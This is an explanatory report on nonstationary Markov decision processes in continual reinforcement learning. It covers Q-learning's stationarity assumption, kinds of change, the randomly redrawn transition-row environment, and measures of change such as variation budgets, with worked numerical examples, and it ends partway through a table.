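# Nonstationary Markov decision processes as a model of continual learning

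## What is a Markov decision process, and how can one change over time?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions in an environment that responds partly at random. At each time step, the agent sees the current state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good behaviour from such experience, usually starts from this model. Its applications include inventory control, recommender systems and robotics.

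In the textbook version, the probabilities never change, so an agent can in principle learn them once, work out what to do and stop learning. In a nonstationary Markov decision process, the transition probabilities or rewards change over time. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, gives the example of a traffic junction where an agent sets the length of the green light. The inflow of cars varies with the hour and with events in the city, so the same green light leaves different queues at different times. The agent has to keep learning, which is why researchers use such processes as a model of continual learning.

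### A machine with two states

Suppose a workshop machine is either sound or worn. At each step its operator, the agent, can run it or repair it.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that it is sound next | Chance that it is worn next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | run | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| sound | repair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| worn | run | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| worn | repair | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two numbers on each line form a transition row, which gives the probability of each next state for one state and one action. The rows together form the transition kernel $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

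A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, one policy repairs the machine whenever it is worn, and another never repairs it. The simplest way to score a policy is by its average reward, the long-run reward per time step. Under the repairing policy, the machine has a 0.8 chance of being sound at the next step whatever its condition now, so in the long run the reward is 1 on 80 percent of steps and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.8. Without repairs, the machine eventually wears out and stays worn, so the average reward is 0.5.

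The other common score is discounted value. It multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and adds everything up:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow policy } \pi\right]$$

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ suits an agent that expects to last about ten steps. With that discount, the repairing policy has a value of 8.2 from the sound state and 7.2 from the worn one, compared with roughly 6.8 and 5 for never repairing. Both scores favour repair here, though they can disagree. Average reward is the more natural choice for an agent that expects to continue indefinitely. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally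 Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it as the objective for continual learning because it emphasizes long-term performance.

An action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows a given policy afterwards. For the best policy, the four action values of the machine are:

- sound: 8.2 for running, 7.38 for repairing
- worn: 6.98 for running, 7.2 for repairing

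An agent that has these four numbers does not need the transition table. In each state, it picks the action with the larger number.

### Q-learning and the assumption behind it

Q-learning is a method for estimating action values from experience alone. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that it works, under conditions that matter a good deal for what follows. After each step the agent changes one entry in its table of estimates:

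$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has just left, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward it received and $s'$ the state it reached. The expression $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$ is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action $b$, according to the current table. Subtracting $Q(s,a)$ gives the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to $Q(s,a)$.

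Suppose the table is already correct and the operator repairs a worn machine with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the repair works, the fresh estimate is $0.9 \times 8.2 = 7.38$ and the entry rises from 7.2 to 7.218. If it fails, the fresh estimate is $0.9 \times 7.2 = 6.48$ and the entry drops to 7.128. Failures move the entry four times as far as successes but happen a quarter as often, so on average the entry stays at 7.2.

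Watkins and Dayan showed that the estimates converge to the true action values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$th attempt meets both conditions. The infinite sum lets the estimates move far enough to correct any bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations die away. With a constant step size of 0.1, the sum of squares is infinite, so a few unlucky repairs can always shift the estimate noticeably.

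The problem's set-up also requires the process to be stationary, which means that its transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every time step. In their proof, Watkins and Dayan treat each past step as a card in a deck, with the newest on top. To simulate an action, a player searches down the deck for a card with the same state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to its step size, and otherwise throws it away and keeps looking. The accepted card supplies the reward and the next state. The learner's current estimates are exactly the optimal action values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real process, because stationarity makes every card an unbiased sample of that process.

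If the process changes partway through, the deck mixes cards from two different processes. With step size $1/n$, every card for a given state and action carries the same weight. If 10,000 repairs with a success rate of 0.8 are followed by 1,000 with a success rate of 0.05, repairs in the deck succeed about 73 percent of the time, a rate the machine never had.

The shrinking step size also makes the error slow to correct. Once the success rate has dropped to 0.05, the repairing policy earns 0.2 per step and never repairing earns 0.5, so the operator should stop repairing. The operator will do so when the estimate for repairing falls from 7.2 to below 6.98, the estimate for running. If the other estimates stay fixed, this takes about four attempts on average for a learner with a constant step size of 0.1, while a learner with step size $1/n$ that has already made 10,000 attempts needs about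 4,000 more.

### Ways for a process to change

To describe a changing process, one replaces the single kernel $P$ by a sequence of kernels $P_t$, one for each time step. Padakandla writes the time steps at which something changes, the change points, as $T_1, T_2, \dots$, and numbers the kernels in force between them:

$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P_{k_0}(s' \mid s,a), & t < T_1 \\ P_{k_1}(s' \mid s,a), & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \;\vdots & \end{cases}$$

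Rewards can change in the same way. If the machine's repair row goes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.05, 0.95) at step 1,000, then $T_1 = 1000$ and the kernels $P_{k_0}$ and $P_{k_1}$ differ only in that row. If $T_1 = \infty$, the process is stationary. At the other extreme, the kernel changes at every step. The notation doesn't limit the changes, so a separate assumption has to. Choi, Yeung and Zhang observe in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that learning is impossible if the changes have no regularity at all.

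In the most familiar kind of regularity, the kernel changes abruptly at certain steps, called change points, and stays constant between them. A change can make the old policy suboptimal immediately. The operator who keeps repairing after step 1,000 loses 0.3 reward per step in the long run. This is the simplest case of dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy for the current process.

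Gradual drift has no such jumps. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) considers cases like a glider in moving air, and assumes that the distance between the same transition row at two times is at most a constant times the time elapsed. The best policy can still switch suddenly under drift. If the success rate of repairs starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.001 per step, repairing stops being worthwhile (by average reward) when the rate reaches 0.2, after 600 steps. But the two policies earn nearly the same average reward around then, so an operator who notices a little late loses very little.

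Some processes switch among a few recurring modes. Choi and colleagues give the example of an elevator system with a morning rush hour, an evening rush hour and the quiet time outside them. Each mode is an ordinary Markov decision process, and a fixed set of probabilities governs the switches. Remembering earlier modes is useful here because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a learner that only keeps up with the latest conditions has to start over every time the morning rush returns. Gradual drift can also recur. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), an unobserved parameter that affects the transitions drifts, for instance along a noisy sine wave, and so returns to earlier values.

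When changes are fresh random draws, by contrast, earlier transition probabilities return only by coincidence. Each change replaces transition probabilities with new ones that are independent of the old ones, as in the environment with randomly redrawn rows, the main model of continual learning in this report. What the agent knew about a replaced row becomes useless, while its knowledge of the other rows remains as good as before, and the agent isn't told which rows were replaced.

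These distinctions affect how a learner should use its past experience. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and which adapt only through the history they receive as input. They argue that keeping the whole history may be good enough when rewards drift slowly but does harm after an abrupt change in what the actions do, and that old records can become useful again if an earlier mode returns. They therefore ask researchers to report separately what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is to the agent.

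Changes in the process also differ in whether the agent influences them. In all the examples above, the process changes regardless of what the agent does, which *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) calls passive nonstationarity. The nonstationarity would be active if, for example, a machine's spare parts deteriorated faster the more often the operator repaired the machine.

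### Change as a hidden variable

Now suppose that the success rate of repairs depends on whether the spare parts are genuine or faulty. A repair works with probability 0.8 with genuine parts and 0.05 with faulty ones. At each step, the supply has a 1 percent chance of switching from one kind to the other. To an operator who sees only the machine, the repair row changes abruptly at unpredictable times.

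Someone who can also see the parts has a different problem. The state is now a pair, such as (genuine, worn), and there are four of them. The probability of going from one pair to another is the probability of the switch in supply multiplied by the probability of the change in the machine. A repair in (genuine, worn) leads to:

- (genuine, sound) with probability $0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792$
- (genuine, worn) with probability $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$
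- (faulty, sound) with probability $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$
- (faulty, worn) with probability $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$

These numbers never change, so the larger process is stationary. One fixed policy is best in it: repair a worn machine when the parts are genuine, and run it when they are faulty.

Choi and colleagues use this construction to turn any process with recurring modes into a partially observable Markov decision process, a fixed process in which the agent sees only part of the state. Khetarpal and colleagues extend the point to every nonstationary Markov decision process. If no other hidden variable works, time itself can serve as one, since a kernel that depends on $t$ is a fixed kernel on pairs $(s, t)$. Whether a process is nonstationary therefore depends partly on what the agent can see. Similarly, when an agent is among other agents that are learning, its surroundings seem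 to change because it cannot see how their policies are changing.

How much the rewriting helps depends on the hidden variable. An agent can visit a state many times but each moment only once, and Lecarpentier and Rachelson stress that it cannot explore time at will. Adding time to the state therefore helps a learner only if the kernel depends on time in some regular way. The rewriting helps much more when the hidden variable is one of a few recurring modes. Choi and colleagues tested their model on a traffic-light problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions. By their formulas, a model that separates modes from states has 393 parameters, against 1,152 for a general hidden-state model of the same problem, and in their experiments it learned faster and from less data. Kernels redrawn at random fall somewhere in between. The hidden variable is then the current kernel, which practically never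 repeats, but the rule for redrawing it stays fixed, so the larger process is stationary and can have a well-defined long-run average reward.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning from an unending stream of experience, gaining new knowledge while keeping the old knowledge that is still useful. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. The best-known failure in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses abilities it learned earlier as it adapts to recent experience.

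Kumar and colleagues call forgetting "catastrophic" only when the lost information would have been useful again. An operator who forgets how well repairs used to work will make worse decisions if genuine parts return, but forgetting does no harm if every change is a fresh random draw.

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, emphasises that whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the policies and learning rule available to the agent. If the operator's policies can depend only on the machine, none of them stays best, so the search never ends. The operator can find the best policy and stop searching if policies can also depend on the parts.

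## How does redrawing transition probabilities at random create a continual learning problem?

Kumar and colleagues built the environment with randomly redrawn rows of transition probabilities to test agents whose actions have delayed consequences. Their monograph dates from 2023 and was published in *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* in August 2025.

The environment has 10 states and 3 actions. Each of the 30 state-action pairs has its own transition row, which gives the probability of moving to each of the 10 states. All 30 rows start as random draws. At every later step, each row is independently redrawn with a small probability η, the resampling rate. The agent always sees its current state but never the rows.

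### Drawing a row

The rows come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of picking a list of probabilities at random. It has one positive parameter for each entry in the list. With parameters $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_{10}$, the probability density of a list $(p_1, \dots, p_{10})$ is

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_{10}) \propto p_1^{\beta_1 - 1} \times p_2^{\beta_2 - 1} \times \dots \times p_{10}^{\beta_{10} - 1}$$

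If every parameter is 1, all lists are equally likely. If the parameters are equal and very large, nearly every draw is close to (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). Kumar and colleagues set each parameter to 1/10. Each factor is then $p_i^{-0.9}$, which grows without limit as $p_i$ approaches 0, so draws tend to have most entries almost zero and a few that carry nearly all the probability.

Another way to produce the same draws is to take ten independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/10 and divide each by their total. These numbers average 0.1, but half of them are below 0.0006, so one or two large ones usually make up most of the total. A typical row might have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.02 for four of the states and almost nothing for the other six. On average, the most likely next state gets about two-thirds of the probability, compared with 0.29 if all the parameters were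 1.

This concentration makes the rows worth learning. If every row were close to uniform, the three actions would lead to the same places and the agent would have nothing to choose between. Concentrated rows are also quick to learn. Suppose an agent knows the Dirichlet parameters and has tried an action $n$ times since the last redraw, reaching state $i$ on $n_i$ of those occasions. Its best estimate of the probability of reaching $i$ next time is

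$$\frac{n_i + 0.1}{n + 1}$$

A single try therefore raises the estimated probability of the state it led to from 0.1 to 0.55. If the parameters were 1, the estimate would rise only to 0.18.

### The goal and its reward

One of the ten states is the goal, and the agent knows which. It receives a reward each time it arrives there and nothing otherwise. The size of the reward depends on the current rows. Whenever a row changes, the simulation recomputes the reward in three steps:

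1. It finds the best policy for the current rows, using a discount factor of 0.9.
2. It works out $d_g$, the share of time that this policy would spend in the goal state in the long run.
3. It sets the reward for arriving at the goal to $0.5/d_g$.

A policy that spends a fraction $d_g$ of its time in the goal and earns $0.5/d_g$ on each arrival earns an average of 0.5 per step. The policy can be found before the size of the reward is known, because multiplying the only reward by a positive number multiplies every action value by the same number, so the best policy stays the same. This policy is only near-optimal for average reward, since a discount factor of 0.9 puts extra weight on arriving soon, so Kumar and colleagues describe the target of 0.5 as approximate.

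The scaling is meant to reduce noise. Some random draws make the goal easy to reach and others make it hard, so without scaling, an agent's average reward would depend heavily on its draws. With scaling, an agent that earns 0.4 per step is doing fairly well whatever the draws. But scaling also makes rewards change along with the transitions, because a redraw anywhere can alter $d_g$ and therefore the reward for reaching the goal from every other state.

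### One redraw, step by step

A smaller version with four states shows what a redraw can do. Every action from the goal leads to a hub. At the hub, one action leads to a state called left and another to one called right. From left, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The probability from right is 0.3.

The best policy goes left. A round trip takes one step from the goal to the hub, one step from the hub to the left state, and an average of $1/0.9 = 1.11$ steps from there back to the goal. The agent therefore spends a fraction $d_g = 1/3.11 = 0.32$ of its steps at the goal, and the reward is 1.56.

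A redraw then replaces the row at left, and the probability of reaching the goal from there falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A round trip through left now takes 12 steps on average, compared with 5.33 through right, so the best policy switches to right.

| | Before the redraw | After the redraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal from left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of reaching the goal from right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
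| Best action at the hub | go left | go right |
| Share of time in the goal, $d_g$ | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Reward for reaching the goal | 1.56 | 2.67 |
| Action value of going left from the hub | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Action value of going right from the hub | 4.07 | 4.76 |

The hub's rows haven't changed, but its best action has, because an action's value depends on what the agent can do from the state it leads to. The value of going right has also changed, although no row on that route did. Reaching the goal now yields more reward, which outweighs the slower trips that follow.

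An agent that keeps going left earns $2.67/12 = 0.22$ per step instead of 0.5. It can't detect this from the transition probabilities at the hub, which haven't changed. The size of the reward doesn't help much either, because each arrival at the goal gives a larger reward than before. The agent has to notice that left has become a bad place to be, and then lower its estimate of the value of going left from the hub.

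A redraw can also improve a route that the agent isn't using. Suppose that left stays at 0.9 and the chance of reaching the goal from right rises from 0.3 to 1. Going right is now slightly better, but an agent that always goes left never observes the new transitions directly. The best policy now spends a third of its time in the goal, so the reward scaling lowers the reward from 1.56 to 1.50. A clever enough agent could infer from this drop that the goal had become easier to reach, but an ordinary Q-learner would not.

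### Do the best agents ever stop learning?

Abel and colleagues define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which none of the best available agents can ever stop learning. To make "stop" precise, they begin with a set of simple behaviours, which they call a basis. For a Markov decision process, the basis could be all the policies that depend only on the current state. Abel and colleagues then describe any more complicated agent as searching the basis by switching among its members in response to experience. An agent has stopped learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member of the basis forever.

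Abel and colleagues give an example with 10 fixed Markov decision processes, each with a different best policy, and a 0.001 probability at each step of switching from one to another. They compared two Q-learners, both of which acted at random 15 percent of the time. One kept its step size at 0.1 and the other shrank it to zero. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call this conclusion unsurprising, and it can be argued simply without the experiment, because whichever policy an agent settles on stops being the best one at the next switch.

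The same test works for redrawn rows. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies that assign one action to each state, and these are a natural basis. Suppose an agent settles on one of them. Redraws eventually replace every row that the policy was chosen for, and from then on it does no better than a policy picked at random. By symmetry, such a policy spends a tenth of its time in each state, including the goal state. If η is small, an agent that keeps learning has time to find a good policy between redraws and can get much closer to 0.5 per step. So every agent that settles is worse than some agent that doesn't, and the environment meets the definition.

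The environment would fail the test if η were 1. Every row would then be new at every step, so experience would not help the agent predict the next transition. All policies would earn the same reward, and an agent could settle on any of them without losing anything. The environment is a continual learning problem only because its rows last long enough for the agent to benefit from learning them.

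As with the machine operator, whether the problem counts as continual learning also depends on which policies are considered, here set by the choice of basis. A learning rule is itself a fixed function from histories to actions. If the basis includes the best such rule, an agent can adopt it at the start and never search again, even though the rule keeps revising its estimates. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly any continual problem stops being one under some other basis. They argue that any definition of learning probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that memory, computing power and the design of the agent narrow the choice in practice. That seems reasonable for redrawn transition probabilities, where policies that depend only on the current state are the obvious first choice of basis.

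### What independent redraws leave out

The environment is easy to describe and analyse because new rows are independent of old ones, but this independence also removes several things that people usually want from continual learning.

Redrawing the rows is extremely unlikely to restore old conditions. A new row has the same most likely next state as the row it replaces one time in ten, but the chance that all 30 rows match an earlier set even this loosely is about $10^{-30}$. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a more demanding target, in which changes may be abrupt or gradual, earlier conditions may recur, and the effects of an agent's actions may persist. Redrawing the rows produces only abrupt changes, which the agent cannot influence. Even in the example of Abel and colleagues, the same 10 processes keep recurring.

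Knowledge doesn't transfer either, whether from an old row to its replacement or from one row to the other 29. Most real problems allow some transfer. Someone who has learned to drive one car, for example, can drive another. Kumar and colleagues open their monograph with the hope of agents that develop increasingly sophisticated skills over a long lifetime, but their third case study leaves almost no room for that. The agent can accumulate knowledge only about the process that generates the rows, namely how often they change and how concentrated they tend to be. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that a more sophisticated agent could learn good settings for its own learning rule in this way. That would be a real but narrow skill, and the agent could build little on it.

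*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the monograph, criticises common benchmarks for changes that are abrupt and unnatural. It also argues that extra capacity soon stops helping on existing benchmarks, and calls for environments where a larger agent always does substantially better because the world is too big for any agent to store. The paper doesn't discuss redrawn rows, but the criticism applies to them. A Q-learner in this environment needs a table of 30 numbers. Some extra memory would help it keep track of how old its evidence is, but a million times more would be wasted.

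In the redrawn-row environment, even an agent with unlimited memory and computing power would have to keep learning, because each redraw creates information that no past experience contains. This fits a little awkwardly with the monograph's central claim that limits on computation make continual learning hard. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* instead favours an environment that an agent without limits would eventually understand completely but that keeps surprising a limited one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats the agent as a small part of the environment's own computation. No agent in this setting can be as large as its world, and the changes it has to adapt to come from its own shifting behaviour rather than from random redraws.

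*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that Markov decision processes and the search for optimal policies are at odds with the goals of continual learning. The redrawn-row environment is still an ordinary Markov decision process with an optimal policy at every moment, and its reward scaling depends on computing that policy. *Position* adds that deployed agents can rarely count on revisiting earlier states, whereas an agent in a ten-state environment revisits them all the time.

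These objections are mostly right about what the environment leaves out, but they cast more doubt on how far its results generalise than on whether it is useful. Kumar and colleagues present their case studies as simple experiments for developing intuitions, and they note that in real applications people usually can't write down the probabilities that govern what an agent will observe. With redrawn rows, the experimenter knows all of these probabilities, and so can compute the best policy at any step, change η while holding everything else fixed, and be sure that a drop in performance isn't due to some unnoticed similarity between old and new conditions. Despite its objections, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* also aims to keep the ability to test algorithms quickly at a small scale. An agent that can't keep up with 30 independent rows is unlikely to cope with a larger world that changes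 as fast and has no more structure to exploit. Success with 30 rows is much weaker evidence about how an agent would do in a larger world, because it requires neither recall of old conditions nor transfer to new ones.

### When forgetting costs nothing

Kumar and colleagues argue that forgetting is harmful only when the lost information would have been useful again. If they are right, the lack of recurrence matters less. They tested this principle on Permuted MNIST, a problem with no delayed consequences. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambles the pixels of every image in one fixed way, and a neural network has to learn to recognise the scrambled digits. Kumar and colleagues also shuffled the labels, so that in a given task every 3 might be labelled a 5. One scrambling returned at every other task, and the other 99 appeared once each.

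Each task lasted 2,000 steps and had 400 different images. At each step, the network trained on 16 incoming images and 16 older ones from a memory, which held a random sample of all the images seen so far. One agent's memory could hold 1 million images and the other's could hold 1,000. By the end of a task, both agents had seen each of the task's images about 80 times, enough to learn them perfectly.

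Kumar and colleagues then followed each agent's accuracy on the second scrambling, which never came back. The agent with the large memory still classified those images accurately later on, while the one with the small memory soon forgot them. But the two agents had about the same average accuracy on incoming images.

The result follows partly from the experiment's design. Remembering a task that never returns can improve accuracy on incoming images only if it helps with later tasks, and Kumar and colleagues shuffled the labels to make such help unlikely. Over three runs, the experiment showed that the networks did get little or no benefit from the larger memory.

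In Permuted MNIST, whether forgetting hurts an agent depends on how capable the agent is. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues describe an agent with unlimited memory and computing power that stores every image from the first task. To master a new task, it only has to work out how the pixels and labels have been rearranged. For images of 784 pixels, that takes about 6,400 bits of information, and each new image rules out a great many possibilities. The agent can then match every scrambled image to its stored original, so it would do much worse if it discarded the old images. But when a row of transition probabilities is redrawn at random, no agent does worse for forgetting the old row, because the old row contains no information about the new one.

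Forgetting can do little harm even when the forgotten information becomes useful again. In a second comparison, Kumar and colleagues wiped one agent's network and memory after every task, so that it had to relearn the recurring scrambling each time. Wiping hurt performance when tasks lasted 2,000 steps. When they lasted 20,000, the agent did only slightly worse than one that kept everything, since relearning took up a small part of each task. Wiping helped when the network was very small, because a network with 10 units in each hidden layer got worse over time if it was never reset. The lack of recurrence in the redrawn-row environment is therefore a serious omission mainly for problems where old conditions return often but briefly, like the rush hours in the elevator example.

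The agent can forget what it learned about a row without loss only if the row has since been redrawn, and it doesn't know which rows have been. If it discards everything whenever its reward drops, it may lose 29 accurate estimates to get rid of one outdated one, but if it discards nothing, it keeps trusting the outdated one. How much it should trust its estimate of a row that it last tried 500 steps ago depends on η.

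## What sets the rate of change?

A row stays unchanged for one step with probability 1 − η, so it stays unchanged for 500 steps with probability $(1-\eta)^{500}$. If η is 0.0001, this probability is 95 percent, and an estimate from 500 steps ago is almost as good as a new one. If η is 0.001, it is 61 percent. If η is 0.01, it is below 1 percent, and an estimate that old is nearly useless.

A row lasts 1/η steps on average, but lifetimes vary widely because every step has the same chance of a redraw. If η is 0.0001, the average lifetime is 10,000 steps, yet half of all rows last less than about 6,900. A row's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last, so one that has already lasted 10,000 steps will last another 10,000 on average.

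With 30 rows, the environment changes much more often than any single row. The chance that at least one row changes in a given step is $1-(1-\eta)^{30}$, or roughly 30η when η is small. Kumar and colleagues ran each of their simulations for 250,000 steps. If η were 0.0001, for example, each row would be replaced about 25 times in a simulation, for a total of about 750 changes, or one every 333 steps. After 500 steps, each estimate would still have a 95 percent chance of being current, but the chance that all 30 were current would be only 22 percent.

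### How big is a redraw?

The resampling rate sets how often rows change but not by how much. The usual measure of size is the summed absolute difference, which adds up the changes in each next state's probability, ignoring their signs. It is 0 for identical rows and 2 for rows with no possible next states in common. When the machine's repair row went from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.05, 0.95), the difference was 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

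For a random redraw, the average difference has an exact formula. Each entry in a Dirichlet row follows a beta distribution, the version of the Dirichlet for two outcomes. Its parameters here are 0.1 for the entry itself and 0.9 for the other nine entries together. The old and new values of an entry, $X$ and $Y$, are independent draws from this distribution. For parameters $a$ and $b$, their mean absolute difference is

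$$\mathbb{E}|X-Y| = \frac{4}{a+b}\cdot\frac{B(a+b,\,a+b)}{B(a,a)\,B(b,b)}, \qquad B(x,y)=\frac{\Gamma(x)\,\Gamma(y)}{\Gamma(x+y)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Since $0.1+0.9=1$ and $B(1,1)=1$, this simplifies to

$$\frac{4}{B(0.1,0.1)\,B(0.9,0.9)} = \frac{4}{19.71\times 1.226} = 0.165$$

Summed over the ten entries, the average difference between the old and new rows is 1.65, so they share only about 17 percent of their probability. If all the Dirichlet parameters were 1, the average difference would be 0.95. Concentrating the probability on fewer entries makes the rows worth learning, but it also makes them change more with each redraw.

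A big change in a row doesn't always matter to the agent. If the best policy never takes a particular action, and that action's new row is no better than the old one, the same policy is still best and its average reward doesn't change.

### Counting changes and adding up their sizes

Researchers who prove guarantees for changing processes usually describe the rate of change by a total over $T$ steps. The simpler total is the number of changes, $L$, which is the number of change points in those $T$ steps. The other is the variation budget, $V$. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define one sum for rewards and another for transitions, and $V$ is the two together:

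$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a}\left|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\right| \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|P_{t+1}(s'\mid s,a)-P_t(s'\mid s,a)\right|$$

Here $r_t(s,a)$ is the mean reward for action $a$ in state $s$. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) uses the same two sums. Because of the maximum, each step adds only the largest change in a mean reward to one sum and the largest change in a row to the other.

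In the four-state example, the chance of reaching the goal from left fell from 0.9 to 0.1, a difference of 1.6 when summed over next states. The mean reward at left fell from 0.9 × 1.56 = 1.40 to 0.1 × 2.67 = 0.27, a change of 1.13. The mean reward at right rose by 0.33 because of the scaling, but this doesn't count because it is the smaller change. The redraw therefore adds 1.6 + 1.13 = 2.73 to $V$ and 1 to $L$.

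Both totals are useful because they measure gradual change differently. If the success rate of repairs drops from 0.8 to 0.2 in one step, $L$ is 1 and $V$ is 1.2. If it falls by 0.001 per step for 600 steps, $L$ is 600 but $V$ is still 1.2. A guarantee in terms of $L$ would therefore be weaker for the slow decline than for the sudden drop.

For redrawn rows, η gives the expected totals almost directly:

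$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx T\left[1-(1-\eta)^{30}\right] \approx 30\,\eta\,T, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{transitions}}] \approx 1.65 \times 30\,\eta\,T$$

The second approximation works for small η because two rows rarely change at the same step. If η is 0.0001, this happens about once in 250,000 steps. The illustrative run therefore has an $L$ of about 750 and a transition part of $V$ of about 1,240.

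The reward part is harder to bound. The reward for reaching the goal is $0.5/d_g$, which has no upper limit because a redraw can make the goal almost unreachable. Ortner and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, and Cheung and colleagues assume the same of mean rewards. Their theorems would apply only if the rewards were scaled down to that range, but no scaling factor chosen in advance works for every possible draw.

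Both $L$ and $V$ grow in proportion to $T$, because the rule for redrawing is the same at every step and each step adds the same expected amount. Regret guarantees that rely on $L$ or $V$ growing more slowly than $T$ are therefore of limited use for redrawn rows. In probability theory, a process with an unchanging rule can count as stationary, even though the decision process here is called nonstationary. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) warns that these two uses of the word are easy to confuse.

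Ortner and colleagues also consider the total change in the best achievable average reward. That total would be a poor measure here because the reward scaling keeps the best average reward close to 0.5 after every redraw. It would stay low even if the best policy changed constantly.

### Drift and hidden modes

$L$ and $V$ limit the total change but allow all of it to happen at once. The Lipschitz condition of Lecarpentier and Rachelson instead limits how far each row can move per step to a constant $c$, with a similar limit for rewards. They measure this movement by Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to go. If a gust shifts 10 percent of a glider's landing probability to a neighbouring spot, the Wasserstein distance is much smaller than if it shifts the same 10 percent across the valley, although the summed absolute difference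 is 0.2 in both cases.

If the machine's two states are a distance of 1 apart, $c$ is 0.001 for the slowly failing repairs. When rows are redrawn, a row can change almost completely in one step, so $c$ has to be large enough to allow any possible change, which makes the condition useless.

In AR(1) drift, a coefficient φ sets the rate of change. Kumar and colleagues use this drift for the mean rewards in a bandit, a decision problem with only one state. At each step, the mean reward of an action becomes φ times its old value plus fresh noise, which is scaled to keep the spread of the mean reward constant. The mean reward never changes if φ is 1 and is new at every step if φ is 0. The correlation between its values $k$ steps apart is $\phi^k$. For a redrawn transition probability, the correlation is $(1-\eta)^k$, so φ corresponds to 1 − η.

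The two kinds of change can still have very different variation budgets. A redrawn quantity stays constant for a long time and then jumps, while a drifting one moves slightly at every step and often moves back. For example, suppose one quantity drifts with φ = 0.9999 and another with the same spread is redrawn with probability 0.0001 at each step. Both lose correlation with their past values equally fast, but the drifting quantity accumulates 100 times as much variation.

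When a process switches among hidden modes, its rate of change comes from a switching matrix. Each entry $q(e' \mid e)$ is the probability that mode $e'$ follows mode $e$. For the workshop's genuine and faulty spare parts, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each mode lasts 100 steps on average, and each switch changes the repair row by 1.5. Over 250,000 steps, $L$ is about 2,500 and $V$ about 3,750, roughly three times the illustrative figures for redrawn rows. But neither total measures how much new information there is to learn. Here the operator has only two versions of one row to learn, whereas each of the 750 redraws produces a new row.

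### Fast or slow compared with what?

Whether a given η is fast depends on how quickly the agent can learn. If an agent divides its steps evenly among the 30 state-action pairs, it tries each pair about $1/(30\eta)$ times during the lifetime of that pair's row.

| η | Average row lifetime (steps) | Average steps between changes to any row | Tries per row lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 334 | 333 |
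| 0.001 | 1,000 | 34 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

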